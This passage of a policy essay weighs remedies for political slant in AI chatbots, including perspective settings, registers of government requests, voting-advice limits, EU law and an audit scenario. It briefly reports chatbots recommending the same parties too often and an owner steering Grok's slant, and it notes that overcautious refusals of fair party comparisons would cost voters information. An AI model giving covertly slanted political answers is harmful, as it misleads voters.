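A chatbot could offer a menu of perspectives, such as balanced, progressive, conservative and libertarian. This would be easy to build, since Törnberg and Schimmel shifted the political slant of every model they tested with one sentence about the asker. The menu would show users a choice that chatbots now make by guessing, and let them turn it off.

People who never open the menu would still get the default, so somebody would have to test the default. The settings should change the priorities in an answer, not the facts. If tax revenue fell after a tax cut, the answer should include that under every setting.

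A company could undermine a view it dislikes by offering a weak version of it. Conservatives are the best judges of a "conservative" setting, so an auditor could ask them whether its answers represent their view fairly, much as Stray and colleagues did with balanced answers. The bigger danger is to privacy, because a saved setting records the user's politics, and an advertiser or government might want that record. Companies could reduce this risk by storing the setting on the user's device.

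Another approach is to give people a choice of chatbots. A school system could buy two, or a phone maker could let customers pick one when they set up the phone. Competition authorities could stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the EU might eventually apply its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, to ChatGPT.

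Supplier choice doesn't require an official to judge any answer, but it helps little if the available chatbots lean the same way. Different products can also use the same model. *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a record of questions and answers in the Dutch parliament, reports that the voting aid keus.nl ran on Claude. A voter who checked its advice with Claude would have been consulting much the same source. A rule could require products to name the model they use. Even a government that buys from several companies could give contracts to its political allies.

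### Reporting what governments ask for

Companies could publish every request from a public official to add, change or remove a political answer. A useful entry would include the official's name, the date, the text of the request, any law the official cited and what the company did. If officials had to file the same information, an ombudsman could check the two lists against each other for missing entries.

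Such a register would have included the Missouri attorney general's letters about rankings of presidents. It might also have shown whether India's complaint about Gemini influenced Google's limits on election answers.

A register can't record a phone call that both sides conceal, or a change that a company makes because it expects a complaint. It would also miss slants that owners choose themselves, as Musk did with Grok. Governments could abuse exemptions for national security, so a court should approve any secrecy and set a date for publication. The full text matters because some requests are proper and not censorship, such as when an election office asks a company to correct a polling date.

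### Limits on voting advice

A narrow rule would stop chatbots from telling users which party or candidate to choose, but let them explain records and proposals. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that four chatbots recommended the same two parties far too often, and called on companies to prevent people from using chatbots for voting advice. It also said that AI systems that give such advice should meet the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency. These proposals would apply equally to every party.

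In March 2026, the Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that no Dutch body could act against AI voting aids that failed to be reliable, transparent and understandable. Bikker and Heerma record that the government had stayed out of voting aids because it has to remain neutral in election debates. That is a good reason to keep ministers away from individual recommendations, but an independent regulator could still enforce a general rule. Heerma had started talks with AI companies, and he advised parties that found errors in a voting aid to contact its provider. In July, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament in its *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that voters had been using AI voting aids more often, and that the minister was still studying what the government's role should be.

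In the 2026 elections, companies mostly referred users to information about how to vote. When Americans ask Claude about registration, polling places or election dates, Anthropic shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a service from the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. OpenAI put information from the same organisation directly into ChatGPT, and added live vote counts from the Associated Press in the United States and Brazil. It also banned political advertisements and the use of its products for mass campaign messages. Neither company promised in its election announcement that its chatbot would decline to recommend a candidate.

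An election authority can tell people where to vote, but not which party fits their views. A voting advice application can tell them that, if a good one exists for that election. Someone still has to choose which application the chatbot links to, and a government might prefer one whose questions suit it. A chatbot could avoid this choice by linking to every application that publishes its statements, party positions and scoring rule.

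The definition of "voting advice" is the part most open to abuse. If it included criticism of a party's record, a government could use it to stop chatbots from reporting that its tax cut had reduced revenue. A safer definition would cover only answers that name or rank parties or candidates as choices for a voter. This narrower definition wouldn't cover a comparison that gives one party three paragraphs and the other a single line, so it can't replace audits.

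### What European Union law covers

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. ITM (2025), a German institute for media law, notes that the Act's prohibitions cover all AI systems, including those already on the market. A chatbot that deliberately tricked voters into missing an election might break this rule, but an uneven summary of two tax plans probably wouldn't, because a regulator would have to prove both manipulation and harm.

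The Act also has a high-risk category for systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. Companies may sell these systems, but they must meet requirements such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

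The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what the category covers:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A party's chatbot that tries to win voters over | Yes |
| An AI voting aid that recommends the closest party | Yes |
| A questionnaire with fixed scoring | No, because it isn't an AI system |
| An election authority's chatbot that gives polling times | No |

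Whether a chatbot is classed as high-risk depends on what the company intends it to do, regardless of the result. A chatbot that a party builds to win votes is high-risk even if it persuades nobody, but one that favours a party by accident may not be.

The position of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT is less clear. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards", such as a chatbot that clearly says it can't give voting advice or one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as high-risk, and wants the Commission to say so explicitly. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

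Many useful answers fall between those two examples. The draft counts voting procedures and references to parties' official websites as neutral information. A comparison of two parties' tax plans goes further, but doesn't tell anyone how to vote. A cautious company might refuse to make the comparison to stay out of the high-risk category, and voters would lose a good reason to use a chatbot. The final guidelines could prevent this by listing fair comparisons as permitted information.

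The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines, instead requires very large services to look for and reduce risks that they may not have intended, including risks to civic debate and elections. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

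The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear to them whether the new duties cover those conversations. OpenAI might have to assess the chat function as a "related system". Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission carries it out, since ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine.

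OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request to find out whether ChatGPT's choice of sources favours a party. This access may be the law's most useful contribution, because outsiders could look for the causes of political slant as well as measure it in answers.

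But "risk to elections" is vague, and the Commission is itself a political body. It could press a company to tone down criticism of the EU and call this risk reduction. A public register of its requests would make such pressure harder to hide.

### A slant found three weeks before an election

Suppose that three weeks before an election, an auditor tests a popular chatbot with 1,000 pairs of requests about two parties, such as "Summarise this party's tax plan." Judges who can't see the parties' names decide which answer in each pair is more favourable. They choose Party A's answer in 600 pairs and Party B's in 400.

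The auditor should first rule out chance. If the chatbot favoured neither party, its result would vary around 50% with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of independent pairs. For 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 60% is more than six standard errors from an even split and almost certainly not a matter of luck. For 100 pairs, it is 5 points, and a split at least as uneven as 60–40 would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If the 1,000 pairs are only 20 requests in 50 different wordings, they also provide much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate requests.

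A real difference might still be justified, for example if Party A has published a detailed budget and Party B's figures don't add up. The auditor should therefore check the answers for errors and omissions, and test whether Party A still gets more favourable answers when both parties have provided equally good material.

If the system prompt is public, anyone can check it within minutes for an instruction that favours Party A. Such an instruction would be strong evidence that the slant is intentional, and the company could delete it the same day. If there is no such instruction, the slant probably comes from training or from web sources. Retraining the model in three weeks could introduce new faults, so a temporary instruction to cover both parties in equal depth would be safer. The company would have to repeat the audit afterwards, because Phan and colleagues found that such instructions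 can make answers less helpful.

The auditor also has to decide when to publish. Party B will use the result in its campaign, and a mistaken accusation could do more damage than the slant. But if the auditor waits until after the election, voters will rely on the chatbot without knowing about the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to give the company two days to reply, then publish the questions, answers and reply together. The company could also put a notice on its answers about the election.

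A menu of perspectives wouldn't help much at this stage, because most voters would keep the default. Switching to another chatbot might help, but only if the auditor has given its rivals the same test. A register of government requests could show whether officials had asked for changes that favoured Party A. If they had, that might be an abuse of office. An empty register wouldn't prove that nobody had applied pressure.

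The company could immediately stop recommending either party and refer users to a voting advice application. That would protect voters who ask whom to choose, but not those who ask for a summary of a tax plan. Refusing all political questions would end the slant, but it would also withhold information just as many voters are making up their minds.

EU law would offer little help before polling day. If the chatbot were ChatGPT and the election took place after January 2027, the Commission could demand information from OpenAI, but a full investigation would take much longer than three weeks. The high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027, and even then they might not cover an accidental slant. No regulator should order the chatbot to favour Party B for a while to offset its earlier answers, because that would add a deliberate slant and nobody knows which voters saw the original one.

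The quickest defensible response would be to publish the verified result, tell the chatbot to treat both parties alike, suspend party recommendations, and repeat the test every few days until the election. The table compares the longer-term options.

| Option | Accuracy | Viewpoint freedom | User awareness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing prompts, rules and data summaries | Little direct effect | High | Low, unless others explain them | Good for prompts, poor for training |
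| Independent audits | Good, if they test facts | High, without a pass mark | Good, if results are prominent | Good |
| User-chosen perspectives | Poor, if settings change facts | High | Good | Moderate |
| Several suppliers | Little direct effect | High | Moderate | Good |
| Reporting government requests | Protects accurate answers from pressure | High | Moderate | Poor for informal pressure |
| Refusing voting advice | Prevents bad matches | Moderate | Good, if the refusal is open | Good |
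| Referral to a voting aid or election authority | Good, if the source is reliable | Moderate | Good | Good |
| EU risk assessments | Depends on enforcement | Moderate, because "risk" is vague | Low | Moderate, with data access |
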